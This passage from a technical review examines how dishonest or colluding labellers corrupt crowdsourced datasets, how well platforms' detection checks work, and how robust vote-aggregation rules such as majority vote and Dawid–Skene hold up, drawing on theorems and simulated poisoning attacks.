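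A group that lies only about certain images is harder to catch. If its members falsify one category that makes up 1% of the collection, and the platform draws ten control items for each member at random from the whole collection, about 90% of the members will never see a control item from that category. To catch such a group, a platform needs control items in every category it cares about, which becomes expensive with a thousand categories.

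### Agreement with other labellers

Known answers cost money, so platforms also compare labellers with one another. If honest labellers are right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, two of them will agree on 90.5% of images. A random clicker agrees with them only half the time and is soon detected. A lone adversarial labeller who falsifies 10% of images and gets the rest right agrees with them on 86%. That difference can be detected over several hundred shared images, but an honest person who is right only 90% of the time would have the same agreement rate. The platform could fairly give both less weight, but it could not tell from their agreement rates which one was lying.

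Colluding labellers can defeat this check by agreeing with each other, so researchers look for people who agree too much. Workers do have opportunities to collude. Song and colleagues cite 2016 research that found that many Mechanical Turk workers communicate and collaborate through online forums.

The best measured error rates come from product ratings. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (2014), obtained data from a large e-commerce company on 123 people who had rated 20 products from 1 to 10. Of these, 36 later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 people. Usually, one member does the rating and the others submit copies, slightly changed to hide the copying. They want to be paid without working and don't care about the result.

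KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' program first subtracts each product's average rating from each person's rating, leaving how far that person departs from the crowd. It then compares every pair of people across all the products and flags the pair if their departures follow nearly the same pattern (a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match). The program caught about 95% of the copiers, and 86% of the people it flagged were copiers. That works out to about 6 of the other 87 raters (7%) being wrongly flagged, although some of the six may have been copiers who did not admit it. The program could also make more errors with new workers, because the researchers tried several methods and chose the one that did best on these data and on simulated ratings.

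A false-alarm rate of 7% is bearable when almost a third of the raters are copying, but it would be a serious problem on a platform where colluders are rare. If 100 of 10,000 labellers colluded, a check with the same error rates would flag about 95 of them along with about 700 honest people, so nearly nine out of ten people accused would be innocent.

Although nobody intended any harm, the copying shifted products' average ratings by a median of 5.33%, and by almost 18% in the worst case. Counting each detected group as a single rater reduced the median shift to 0.70%. This is gentler than a ban, because an honest rater whom the program flags by mistake still has some influence on the result.

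Image labels are harder to check in this way than opinions about products. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that when questions have right answers, their program may flag people who agree because they are both right. Song and colleagues designed a method for labels that tries to separate the two cases. It estimates how often each pair of labellers would agree if they worked independently, then looks for pairs that agree more often than that. They applied it to 39 people who had each judged whether 108 photographs showed an Indigo Bunting or a Blue Grosbeak, two easily confused birds.

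The result depended almost entirely on the assumption about honest mistakes. When all honest labellers were assumed to be equally accurate, the method flagged 446 of the 741 pairs. Letting accuracy vary between labellers reduced the count to 305, and also letting each labeller mistake one species for the other more often than the reverse reduced it to zero. With that last assumption, the method recovered the correct species for 88% of the photographs, compared with 76% for majority vote, so zero is probably the most believable count. But nobody knows whether any of these people colluded. On a second set, in which 53 people looked for ducks, the method flagged between 301 and 1,300 of 1,310 pairs, depending on the assumption.

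Colluders who lie selectively are also harder to detect from how often they agree. Two people who are normally right 95% of the time, but who conspire to falsify the same 10% of images, will give matching labels on 91.5% of images, only one percentage point more than an honest pair. Their shared mistakes reveal much more, because they make about ten in every 100 images, while an honest pair would make one in 400. However, a platform can count mistakes only where it knows the right answer, either from control items or because honest labellers won the vote. Where the colluders won, the platform has stored their false label as correct, and the honest labellers appear to be wrong.

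### Speed, behaviour and identity

Labelling time is easy to record, and checking it catches the crudest spammers. Among the workers who failed an attention check in Gadiraju and colleagues' survey, those with more unacceptable answers tended to finish sooner. The correlation was 0.51, so time accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Fast deceivers were the quickest, and smart deceivers took longer. Careful workers who had failed a check by mistake took the longest, so a minimum time would not have excluded them. It would also fail to exclude most adversarial labellers, because a person has to look at the picture to give a believable false label, and that takes as long as giving a true one.

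Programs that learn from many traces of behaviour at once can do better, at least at first. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied people paid to carry out malicious campaigns on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Its detectors identified these workers with 95–99% accuracy, but were highly vulnerable when workers changed their behaviour or when campaign administrators tampered with the training data. Of all the people in these studies, these workers most resemble a hired group that means to deceive a platform, but they were not labelling images. A social media account also leaves a much richer record than a series of clicks on pictures, so detectors of false labellers would probably have less evidence to use.

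Platforms also look for links between Sybil accounts, such as a shared internet address. Like the ESP Game's address check, this misses a group of real people working together. The similarity program of KhudaBukhsh and colleagues covers both cases, because copied answers look alike whether they come from five people or from one person with five accounts. People in the same household or office can easily share an address, and none of these studies measured how often account links catch the right person or accuse the wrong one.

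Requiring labellers to have a good record keeps out spammers whom other customers have already rejected. It does little to stop a patient adversary, who can earn a good record by working honestly for a while. An adversary can also rent an account, which comes with its owner's reputation. Moss, in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, describes click farms and people who rent out accounts, and puts the share of unusable online survey responses at roughly 40%. That figure is for surveys rather than image labelling, and Moss works for CloudResearch, which sells tools and participants for online research and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

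Limiting how many answers each account may supply is more useful against a lone adversary than against a group. If the limit is 0.1% of a project's answers, one person with one account can reach at most 0.1% of the vote, but fifty people who collude could still reach 5%.

Finally, a platform can try to discourage cheating before it happens. *Deterring cheating in online environments* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2015), which included research on Mechanical Turk workers, suggests that warnings could deter cheating better than traditional honour codes. But a warning threatens workers with losing their pay or their account, so it means little to someone who took the job to do damage and expects to lose both.

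### Spam on large annotation projects

Press reports from 2025 about Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data to AI developers, suggest how these checks can break down on a large commercial project. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation that drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, spam from contributors reportedly flooded a programme that Scale ran to train Google's AI systems. The documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

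By these accounts, almost every check on identity and reputation failed. The work often required advanced degrees, but a former manager said nobody verified them. Some people Scale had removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's real internet address. The same manager recalled that another department once assigned 800 spammers to the team, where they spammed every task, and there were too few reviewers to track them down. Many spammers were still paid. Scale's guidelines at times called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded every honest worker there too.

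Other documents suggest that the company also made mistakes about individuals. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, spreadsheets that anyone with the link could open marked some contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". These lists confirm that false alarms happened, but the false-alarm rate can't be calculated without totals.

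A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that its story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". Neither side has said how many bad answers reached Google, so the dispute remains unsettled. Most of the work involved text, so the case is only indirect evidence about image labels.

Everything in these reports suggests that the contributors cheated for money. The former contributor whom *Inc.* interviewed spoke of people making "so much money", and nobody reported an attempt to make Google's models fail. Refusing to pay for bad work removes a spammer's reason to do it, but a saboteur may not care about the money. Heavy spam also makes sabotage easier to hide, because reviewers who cannot keep up with 800 people typing gibberish are unlikely to notice one person who usually answers well but occasionally lies.

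### Labellers who ask a model

The chatbot-written answers at Scale AI are a newer kind of spam. Supervisors there were told to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to recognise ChatGPT's writing from patterns in the text. Such programs can't check image labels, because a click on "car" contains no prose to analyse. The label itself doesn't show whether the labeller had an AI model choose it.

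The other checks would not help much either. A worker who relies on a good model will pass most control items and agree with most other labellers, and could seem to be one of the project's best workers. Accuracy suffers when several workers consult the same model and share its mistakes, as copies of one CAPTCHA-solving program would. Suppose each person and the model get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If three people judge an image independently, the majority will be wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three copy the model, the customer pays for three labels that carry no more information than one, and the majority will be wrong 5% of the time, about seven times as often.

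The reports on Scale AI do not give the share of answers that came from chatbots, and they do not cover people who label photographs. Photo labellers are probably at least as tempted to use AI models, since current ones can identify most everyday objects immediately. Workers who do this have no wish to harm the dataset, and many of their labels will be right. An adversarial labeller could gain more by having a model label the ordinary images, which would build, with almost no effort, the good record that lets a few deliberately wrong labels through.

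## Theory: how many dishonest labellers a voting rule can withstand

None of these checks catches every dishonest labeller, so some false answers reach the vote. Given the rule for combining answers and the share of labellers who lie, one can calculate roughly how many stored labels will be false.

### Majority vote

Suppose labellers answer a yes-or-no question about each image, and the platform takes a majority vote. Honest labellers are right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently. Colluding labellers hold a vote share *s* and always vote for the wrong answer. If the platform picks labellers at random, a vote is wrong either because a colluder cast it or because an honest labeller slipped, so the probability of a wrong vote is

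*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

The stored label is false when more than half of the votes are wrong. With five votes, that means three, four or five wrong ones. There are ten ways to pick the three wrong votes and five ways to pick four, so

error = 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

The table gives the results for honest labellers who are right 90% of the time, with 25 votes for comparison.

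| Vote share *s* | One vote is wrong | Label is false, 5 votes | Label is false, 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 19% | 5.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 26.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 59.3% | 69% |

More votes help in every row except the last, where they do harm. The effect reverses when *q* crosses one half, at *s* = 1 − 1/(2*p*). For *p* = 0.9, the limit is 44% dishonest labellers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition in terms of honest labellers: if some labellers always lie, majority vote is sure to converge on the truth only when the honest share exceeds 1/(2*p*). The limit drops quickly on hard images, to 29% if honest people are right only 70% of the time and 17% if they are right 60% of the time. An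 attacker with a given number of votes would therefore do the most damage by targeting images that honest people already find confusing.

Small groups also do more harm here than they could have done to reCAPTCHA, where the number of captured words grew with the cube of *s*. On a yes-or-no question, honest mistakes supply some of the wrong votes the colluders need. Colluders who cast 1% of the votes raise the five-vote error rate from 0.86% to 1.09%, which adds about 2,400 false labels in a million images. If honest labellers never made mistakes, the same colluders would add about ten false labels per million.

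When there are many possible labels, honest mistakes are spread among them and help the colluders less. If no two honest mistakes coincide, colluders who agree on a label need more votes than the true label gets. Over many votes, this means a share above *p*/(1 + *p*), or 47% when honest labellers are right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9). That is only slightly higher than the 44% needed with two labels, so having more labels protects a dataset mainly against small groups of colluders.

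### Labellers who choose their images

These figures all assume that images are assigned at random. In a project with a million images, five votes on each, and 10,000 labellers who each give 500 answers, three colluding labellers cast 0.03% of the votes. If the platform assigns images at random, the chance that all three label a given image is about six in 100 billion, and the expected number of images that all three label across the whole project is 0.00006.

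If the three dishonest labellers can choose their images, they all pick the same 500 and win the vote on every one, three to two, even if the other 9,997 labellers are perfect. The overall share of dishonest votes is therefore a useful measure only where the platform controls which labellers see which images.

Many projects fall between the two cases. In Google's Crowdsource app, for example, volunteers choose a topic but not a picture. If 1% of an app's answers are on one topic, a group that supplies 0.5% of all answers can cast half the votes on that topic by answering nothing else. By the table, 59% of the topic's five-vote labels would then be false. A platform can prevent this by choosing the topics itself, but volunteers may leave if they are given topics that don't interest them.

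### Learning whom to trust

Majority vote gives a liar the same weight as a careful person. The standard alternative comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes errors in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. Its model gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true class. For the question "is this a cat?", the matrix has two independent numbers, which together determine how strongly an answer counts as evidence.

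| Labeller | Says "yes" to a cat | Says "yes" to something else | A "yes" multiplies the odds of a cat by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always clicks "yes" | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Consistent liar | 10% | 90% | 1/9 |

An answer from either kind of spammer does not change the odds. A liar's "yes" is as strong evidence for "no" as a careful labeller's "no".

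The matrices are unknown at the start, so the method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the matrices. It first guesses the labels, usually by majority vote. It then estimates each labeller's matrix by comparing their answers with those guesses, uses the matrices to weight the votes and guess the labels again, and repeats until the estimates settle.

Suppose three honest labellers are each right on 90% of images and two liars are each wrong on 90%, all independently, and all five label every image. Majority vote gets only 78% of the labels right. When the method scores the labellers against these majority labels, the honest ones match 84% of the time and the liars 32%. The best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the odds that the labeller is right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so an honest vote now counts for about 1.7 and a liar's for about −0.8, which means that a liar's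 "dog" is treated as a modest vote for "cat". The reweighted votes produce better labels, which make the scores more accurate, and with enough images the estimates approach the true 90% and 10%. The platform then has the equivalent of five honest labellers, and its error drops from 22% to 0.9%.

Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, proved that the Dawid–Skene method can work even when most labellers are spammers. In an example they constructed, its error shrinks exponentially as more labellers join, while majority vote never converges to the correct labels.

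A liar can avoid all this by lying about only some images. The model assumes that a labeller's error rate depends only on the true class of the image and that, given the class, labellers err independently. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) points out that these assumptions rule out all collusion except lying all the time. Someone who answers 98% of images correctly and lies about a chosen 2% would get a weight of about 3.9, against 2.2 for an honest person who is right 90% of the time. On those chosen images, the lie would nearly cancel the votes of two such honest people. The optimised attacks that researchers have simulated exploit this weakness.

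### When two explanations fit the same answers

Suppose five people label 100 images and all agree on 80 of them. On the other 20, the same three people say "dog" and the same two say "cat". The three may have conspired to mislabel 20 cats, or the two may have conspired to mislabel 20 dogs. Either conspiracy would produce the same answers, so no calculation based only on the answers can determine which happened. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene will both label the 20 images "dog", because both methods rely on the larger group being honest.

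A control item among the 20 disputed images would settle the dispute. Ten control items drawn at random from all 100 images would include none of the disputed ones about one time in ten, so the platform does better to find the disagreements first and check a few of them itself.

The difficulty arises even when labellers always agree because, as Kleindessner and Awasthi note, they may all be right every time or all be wrong every time. The usual remedy is to assume that labellers are better than chance on average, but Kleindessner and Awasthi show that this is not enough once labellers may collude. They construct a case in which half of the labellers are independent and the other half are free to coordinate. It has two solutions, with the halves' roles swapped, and in both of them every labeller is right more often than not.

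### Guarantees against arbitrary liars

Several groups of researchers have asked how much a platform can still prove when dishonest labellers can do anything, including share their plans. The answers depend heavily on each theorem's assumptions about the honest labellers.

Kleindessner and Awasthi assume that at least *n*/2 + 2 of *n* labellers are honest, meaning that each has an error rate below one half that is the same on every image, and errs independently of everyone else. The rest may collude perfectly. The method can therefore tolerate 48 liars among 100 labellers, three among ten, and none among five.

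Their method uses only the rate at which each pair of labellers agrees. If two people have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, they agree with probability

1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁*e*₂ + 2*c*,

where *c*, the covariance, measures how far their mistakes fall on the same images. For an honest labeller paired with anyone, *c* is zero. Now suppose two rival sets of *n*/2 + 2 labellers could both pass as the honest ones. There are only *n* people, so the sets must share at least four members. Three people whose mistakes are unrelated are enough to work out all three error rates from their agreement, and from those the rates of everyone else follow. The two stories therefore turn out to be the same story. With exactly half the labellers honest there need be no overlap, and the argument collapses.

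The theorem's guarantee requires more data than any labelling project could collect. If the measured agreement rates are off by at most β, the estimated error rates are off by at most a constant times the fourth root of β. Sampling error in an agreement rate shrinks with the square root of the number of shared images, so to make the guaranteed accuracy ten times better, each pair of labellers would need 100 million times as many images in common. The method may be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees.

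The assumption that honest labellers make mistakes independently is also optimistic. A blurred picture misleads many careful labellers at once, so their mistakes coincide, as colluders' mistakes do. In Song and colleagues' data on bird photographs, none of the suspicious pairs of labellers still looked suspicious under a different model of honest mistakes.

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) treats large crowds, in which most pairs of labellers have no images in common. On yes-or-no questions, it defines a labeller's skill as 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. Skill is 0.8 for someone who is right 90% of the time, zero for someone who answers at random and −1 for someone who is always wrong. For two honest labellers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their skills,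 so dividing this difference by the estimated skill of one gives an estimate of the other's. A dishonest labeller can make the resulting estimate as wrong as he likes, so the algorithm discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest estimates for each person, averages the rest, and repeats.

This works if no labeller is compared with more than *F* liars and the network of comparisons is dense enough that, for any two non-overlapping groups, at least one has a member with 2*F* + 1 or more links outside its own group. A tightly knit cluster with few outside links breaks this condition, and liars on those links can cut the cluster off.

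For randomly assigned comparisons, Ma and Olshevsky find that the share of liars the guarantee allows falls as the crowd grows, roughly as 1/(2 ln ln *n*). No fixed share is safe for every crowd size, but the decline is so slow that it hardly matters. With ten billion labellers, more than the population of the Earth, the formula still gives 16%. When people choose what to rate, as on review sites, the network can be sparse in places, and even a few liars may be too many. Ma and Olshevsky propose recommending extra items to users at random. A labelling app could similarly add some pictures from other topics to each volunteer's session.

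#### Honest minorities

All these results require an honest majority. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) remove that requirement, provided the project manager rates a few items personally. In their setting, *n* people rate *n* items, which the manager assigns at random, and the goal is to find the best fraction β of the items. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and α can be well below one half. The other raters may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

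Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are good, so their ratings form one large cluster. Dishonest raters can form clusters too, but if a fraction α of the crowd is reliable, at most 1/α clusters can be as large as the reliable one. If 20% of the crowd is reliable, for example, there are at most five such clusters. The manager rates some random items and follows the cluster that agrees with those ratings.

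Without those ratings the problem has no solution when α is below one half. The liars could copy the honest raters' behaviour, including their consistency and error rate, but apply it to a shuffled list of items. A manager who looked only at the ratings would see two equally large and consistent groups, one approving the cats and the other approving an arbitrary set of pictures.

In this scheme, the manager rates items after everyone else has answered, so labellers cannot learn to recognise the checked items and behave well on those alone. Ordinary control items lack this protection because platforms reuse them.

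With 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the best possible choice if each rater judges on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the manager on the order of ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number grows with the size of the collection, but both are large. For α = β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify, the formulas give 160,000 items per rater and about 740 for the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues think the figure for raters can be reduced, while the figure for the manager is close to the minimum.

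#### What no rule can prevent

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, look for the minimum damage that liars can guarantee. They assume that honest labellers are always right, so every false label comes from a liar, and that liars see the honest answers before giving their own. If each image gets *r* honest votes, and more than *r* liars label every image wrongly, then majority vote gets every label wrong, as does the Dawid–Skene procedure when it starts from majority vote.

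A cleverer voting rule can limit the harm but not remove it. *k* dishonest labellers can each pick a different honest labeller and answer the same images with every answer reversed. A rule that treats all accounts alike cannot tell the two groups apart, so it can only guess at random on images whose honest votes all came from the copied labellers. If each image gets *r* honest votes, the dishonest labellers can spoil at least half of *k*/*r* images under any such rule, with *k*/*r* rounded down before halving. For example, 100 dishonest labellers can spoil at least ten images when each image gets five honest votes.

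Jagabathula and colleagues also give a rule that comes close to this limit. Their simpler algorithm gives each labeller of a disputed image a penalty of one divided by the number of people who gave the same answer. This penalizes lone dissenters, but if six dishonest labellers outvote five honest ones, each dishonest labeller gets a penalty of one sixth and each honest labeller gets one fifth, so the platform would remove the honest labellers. The better version assigns one whole penalty to a single labeller on each side of every dispute, and spreads these penalties among labellers as evenly as it can.

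Suppose five of 2,000 honest people label each of 10,000 images, and six liars label every image wrongly. Majority vote then stores 10,000 false labels. The second scheme gives one person on each side a penalty for each image, so each honest person collects five penalties and each liar about 1,667. For each image, the platform believes the side whose penalised member has the smaller total, so the honest side wins every time. The liars can stay hidden only by lying about few images. In this example, the theorem shows that they can corrupt at most 60 labels, whatever strategy they choose.

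That is a large improvement, but the cap grows if honest people make mistakes, and the scheme heavily penalises anyone who labels many images. On many platforms a few enthusiasts do much of the work, so a platform that used the scheme without checking the results might lose its most productive honest labellers.

#### Later results

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) also uses the statistics of pairs of answers to find large numbers of cooperating liars, and tests on synthetic and real datasets support its method. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) instead considers a single decision, with no past answers to show who is reliable, and allows honest experts' mistakes to coincide.

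If at most *k* of the experts are dishonest, and they make up a small enough share, the best estimate under absolute error is a truncated mean, which drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest. For example, if ten experts vote seven to three for "yes" and up to two may be lying, this leaves five "yes" votes and one "no", which gives "yes" a probability of 0.83. Dropping the same number of reports from both ends never changes which answer is ahead, so a platform that stores only the more likely label would get the same labels from a majority vote.

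Guo and Kong's worst-case loss depends on the proportion of liars, not on the number of experts. A crowd of 1,000 with 100 liars has no better guarantee than a panel of ten with one. The majority-vote table shows better results for larger crowds because it assumes that honest mistakes are independent, so 25 votes correct errors that five do not. When honest labellers all misread the same image, adding more of their votes doesn't correct the mistake.

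### One person, many accounts

Each theorem is stated in terms of labellers, but a platform sees only accounts. If 1,000 honest people are at work, Kleindessner and Awasthi's condition holds against 996 dishonest accounts and fails against 997, whether those accounts belong to 997 people or to one person with a script. A guarantee such as "the method tolerates 48% liars" therefore depends on how well the platform controls who can open an account.

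Adding fake accounts affects each result differently. Majority voting withstands colluders until they reach the 44% limit, which takes 8,000 fake accounts against 10,000 equally active honest ones. In Jagabathula and colleagues' analysis, the damage that no rule can prevent rises in proportion to the number of identities. Steinhardt and colleagues' method keeps working because the manager's own ratings don't depend on the number of accounts, but each rater's work grows with the cube of the factor by which the reliable share shrinks. If that share falls from 50% to 10%, everyone must judge 125 times as many items.

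Sybil accounts can also let a minority of people mislead Dawid–Skene. Suppose five accounts label every image. Two belong to honest people who are right 90% of the time, and three belong to one person who deliberately mislabels 20% of the images and gives the same answers from each account. Those three accounts win every vote, so one person out of three decides every label. Because their answers always match the winning one, the method estimates that they never err. The honest accounts match it only 74% of the time, so the method rates them as much less reliable.

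The difficulty of creating accounts limits such an attack. Jagabathula and colleagues observe that, for most paid tasks, an attacker would have to forge credit cards or bank accounts. Games and CAPTCHAs require neither. A platform can make accounts harder to create by requiring each new one to pass a test. If the test has 50 control items that take five seconds each, 8,000 accounts would need about 560 hours of honest work before they could submit any false labels. That is a serious obstacle for people, but a program that can label the images could do the work at a small computing cost.

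### Games that pay for agreement

The analysis so far assumes that some labellers are dishonest. In a game that awards points for agreement, the scoring can also give ordinary players a reason to stop describing the picture.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) models two players labelling a single image. A set of words describes the image, some more common than others. Each player first chooses between low effort, which brings only the common words to mind, and high effort, which draws on the whole set. The player then decides in what order to type the words. Jain and Parkes look for equilibria, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choices.

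When every match earns the same reward and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for them to put in low effort and enter the most common words first, for practically any distribution of words. If 60% of partners open with "dog" and 10% with "terrier", a player who wants a quick match types "dog", even if she can see that it is a terrier. Players in the model don't benefit from thinking harder, even though it carries no penalty, because the rarer words it turns up are less likely to match.

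If the reward makes players care about matching on rare words instead of speed, typing common words first becomes a losing strategy, and typing the rarest first is an equilibrium. When word frequencies are like those of English, giving each word a fixed number of points more than the next most common one is enough to make high effort an equilibrium as well. Google did give more points for specific labels, but Jain and Parkes cite an analysis by Weber and colleagues that found the difference too small to change players' habits. Weber's group also built a program that played without seeing the image, and it agreed with a human player 81% of the time when there was at least one taboo word.

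Jain and Parkes's model contains only words that belong to the image, so it can produce a vague label, such as "dog" for a terrier, but not a false one. In the earlier version of their work, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* (2008), they mention typing "a" for every image as a possible cheat but leave it outside the model. Ho and Chen, whose work they discuss, treat the game more simply as two people trying to name the same word, so any word is an equilibrium if both players expect it. Players settle on a good description only because the picture makes it the obvious choice, and a published code word would be just as obvious to those who had read it.

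For a rough estimate, suppose an honest match takes ten seconds, a match on the code word takes three, and a player who tries the code word on an honest partner loses one second before describing the picture. If a fraction *c* of partners use the code word, trying it saves seven seconds with probability *c* and loses one with probability 1 − *c*, so it saves time on average once *c* exceeds one in eight. Below that level, players who care only about points should stop using it. Above it, each new user increases the average time saved for the others, so the code word can spread even if nobody wants to harm the dataset. The nonsense words on Google Image Labeler could easily have spread this way, because players could pick them up by watching their partners' guesses.

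The operator can raise the share of players who must know the code word before using it earns more points than honest labelling. If half of all games pair a player with a recording of an earlier honest game, the code word works on only half as many partners, and the required share rises to a quarter. Test images change the incentive only if players lose points for failing them. If the operator instead silently discards the labels of players who fail, the dataset is safer, but the code word earns as many points as before.

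## Simulated attacks on the rules that combine labels

The theorems make the simplifying assumption that honest labellers' mistakes follow a known pattern. To test a voting rule on real mistakes, researchers take the recorded answers from a past crowdsourcing task, use a program to add fake accounts that give dishonest answers, run the rule again and count how many stored labels change.

### Lying only where the vote is close

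An account that lies about every image achieves little against the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how reliable each labeller is and ends up counting a constant liar's "yes" as a "no". Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, worked out what a liar should do instead. Their program picks the dishonest accounts' answers so as to maximise

(stored labels changed) + λ × (estimated reliability of the dishonest accounts),

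where λ sets how much reliability counts. An account's reliability here is the method's own estimate of how often it gives the right answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no".

Attacking accounts can corrupt labels and still keep their reputations, because a false answer lowers an account's reputation only when the platform rejects it. Suppose honest labellers agree nine to one about a picture. The platform would reject a few false answers and mark down the accounts that gave them, so the attacking accounts answer truthfully and gain a little reputation. Where honest labellers split five to four, a few false answers can change the result. The platform then stores the false label as the truth and treats the attacking accounts as accurate and the honest majority as mistaken.

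An account with a good reputation has the most influence on difficult images. Where honest people are right only 70% of the time, an account that seems to be right 98% of the time outweighs four of them. If eight honest people split six to two, the label chosen by the two would win if that account also voted for it.

Miao and colleagues tried the attack on three sets of recorded answers. In the first, 64 people sorted 2,134 photographs of smiling faces into smiles of real enjoyment and other smiles, with about eight answers per photograph. In the second, people judged whether two descriptions referred to the same product (8,315 pairs, three answers each). In the third, people judged whether a tweet about a company was positive (1,000 tweets, 20 answers each). The program had access to every honest answer and to the rule. Each dishonest account received a random set of items, about as many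 as an average honest person had labelled.

When 27% of the accounts were dishonest, nearly half of the stored labels for the smiles changed. Accounts that answered at random, or that always contradicted the honest result, had hardly any effect. The same share of dishonest accounts changed at most 30% of the product labels and 2% of the tweet labels. A larger share of labels changed for the smiles than for the products, even though each smile had more answers, probably because people find smiles hard to judge and more of the votes are close.

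Even two dishonest accounts, giving 250 answers each, changed the smile labels on over 210 photographs, more than a tenth of the total, in a collection with nearly 18,000 honest answers. Neither account necessarily labelled all of those photographs, because false answers also change the estimated reliability of honest people, and therefore how much their votes count on other photographs.

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that some labels are wrong before the attack, and that changing those helps the platform. Honest crowds are also most often wrong when the vote is close. If a fifth of the changed smile labels had been false to begin with, changing 50% of all labels would have raised the error rate by 30 percentage points. That rise would still be ruinous, but the 50% figure overstates the damage.

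### Which rules fail first

Tahmasebian and colleagues measured the accuracy of eight rules on the product pairs and the tweets, with up to 60% of accounts dishonest, by comparing their output with the true answers. The rules included majority vote, Dawid–Skene, the two penalty schemes of Jagabathula and colleagues, and a neural network that labels each item from all the answers to it, without scoring the labellers separately.

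Dawid–Skene and the neural network held up best against accounts that lied about everything. Majority vote lost accuracy steadily as liars joined. Dawid–Skene and similar rules that estimate reliability were more resistant at first, but their accuracy collapsed to zero, far worse than chance, once 40 to 50% of the accounts were dishonest. Presumably these rules had rated the liars as reliable and the honest people as always wrong.

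The ranking changed when the accounts lied only about chosen targets (20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets) and told the truth elsewhere. Dawid–Skene was now among the rules that lost the most accuracy on the targets, because it gave the liars high weights for their true answers. Accuracy over the whole collection rose as more liars joined, because most of their answers were true, so an operator who tracked only that figure would have seen an improvement.

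The neural network and the simpler of the two penalty schemes protected the targets best, although that scheme had done worse than the others against plain lying. Tahmasebian and colleagues say the scheme penalises liars who form the majority on a disputed item. But its penalties are lightest for the larger side, so it is unclear why it worked.

This is the simulated attack closest to what a real group might do. Members only have to agree to mislabel one kind of picture and label the rest honestly, without seeing other people's answers or calculating anything. The attack works best when the group targets a small share of the items. As that share grew large, Dawid–Skene recovered some accuracy, because the attackers mislabeled enough items to lower their own reliability scores.

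Tahmasebian and colleagues also simulated malicious accounts that gave true answers at random, regardless of the item. Against majority vote, every true answer helps the platform. Against rules that estimate reliability, some true answers strengthen the attack, but once more than about 70% of the malicious accounts' answers were true, adding more improved accuracy under every rule.

When the program could see the rule and all the honest answers, as in Miao and colleagues' experiments, every rule's accuracy fell to zero at a much lower share of liars than under plain lying. The neural network did slightly better. The fall to zero is hard to reconcile with Miao and colleagues' result for what appear to be the same tweets, where dishonest accounts made up 27% of the total and changed at most 2% of the labels. Both results can be right only if Dawid–Skene's accuracy drops abruptly somewhere above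 that share.

Optimising the attack helped less when it had a few fixed targets. With few dishonest accounts, simply lying about the targets did more damage than the optimised plan, which skipped some lies to protect the accounts' reputations. The targets in that experiment were about 83 product pairs and only five tweets. Each tweet therefore counted for 20 percentage points, so small differences between rules mean little.

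### Numerical answers and two defences

Some tasks ask for a number instead of a class, such as a rating of how angry a face looks. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, simulated attacks on two rules for combining such answers. Both rules compute a weighted average that gives more weight to people whose answers are usually close to the result. The simulations used 38 people's ratings of emotion in 700 texts, on a scale from −100 to 100, a large set of temperature forecasts for American cities, and an artificial dataset that the researchers generated.

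With 10% dishonest accounts, the attack moved the results for 60 targeted texts by about ten points on the 200-point emotion scale. (The published figure of 93.69 is the average squared shift.) The experiment's design gave each targeted text one false rating and ten honest ones. Under a plain average, a single false rating would have to be more than 100 points from the honest mean to cause a shift that large, so the dishonest accounts' inflated weights probably caused much of it.

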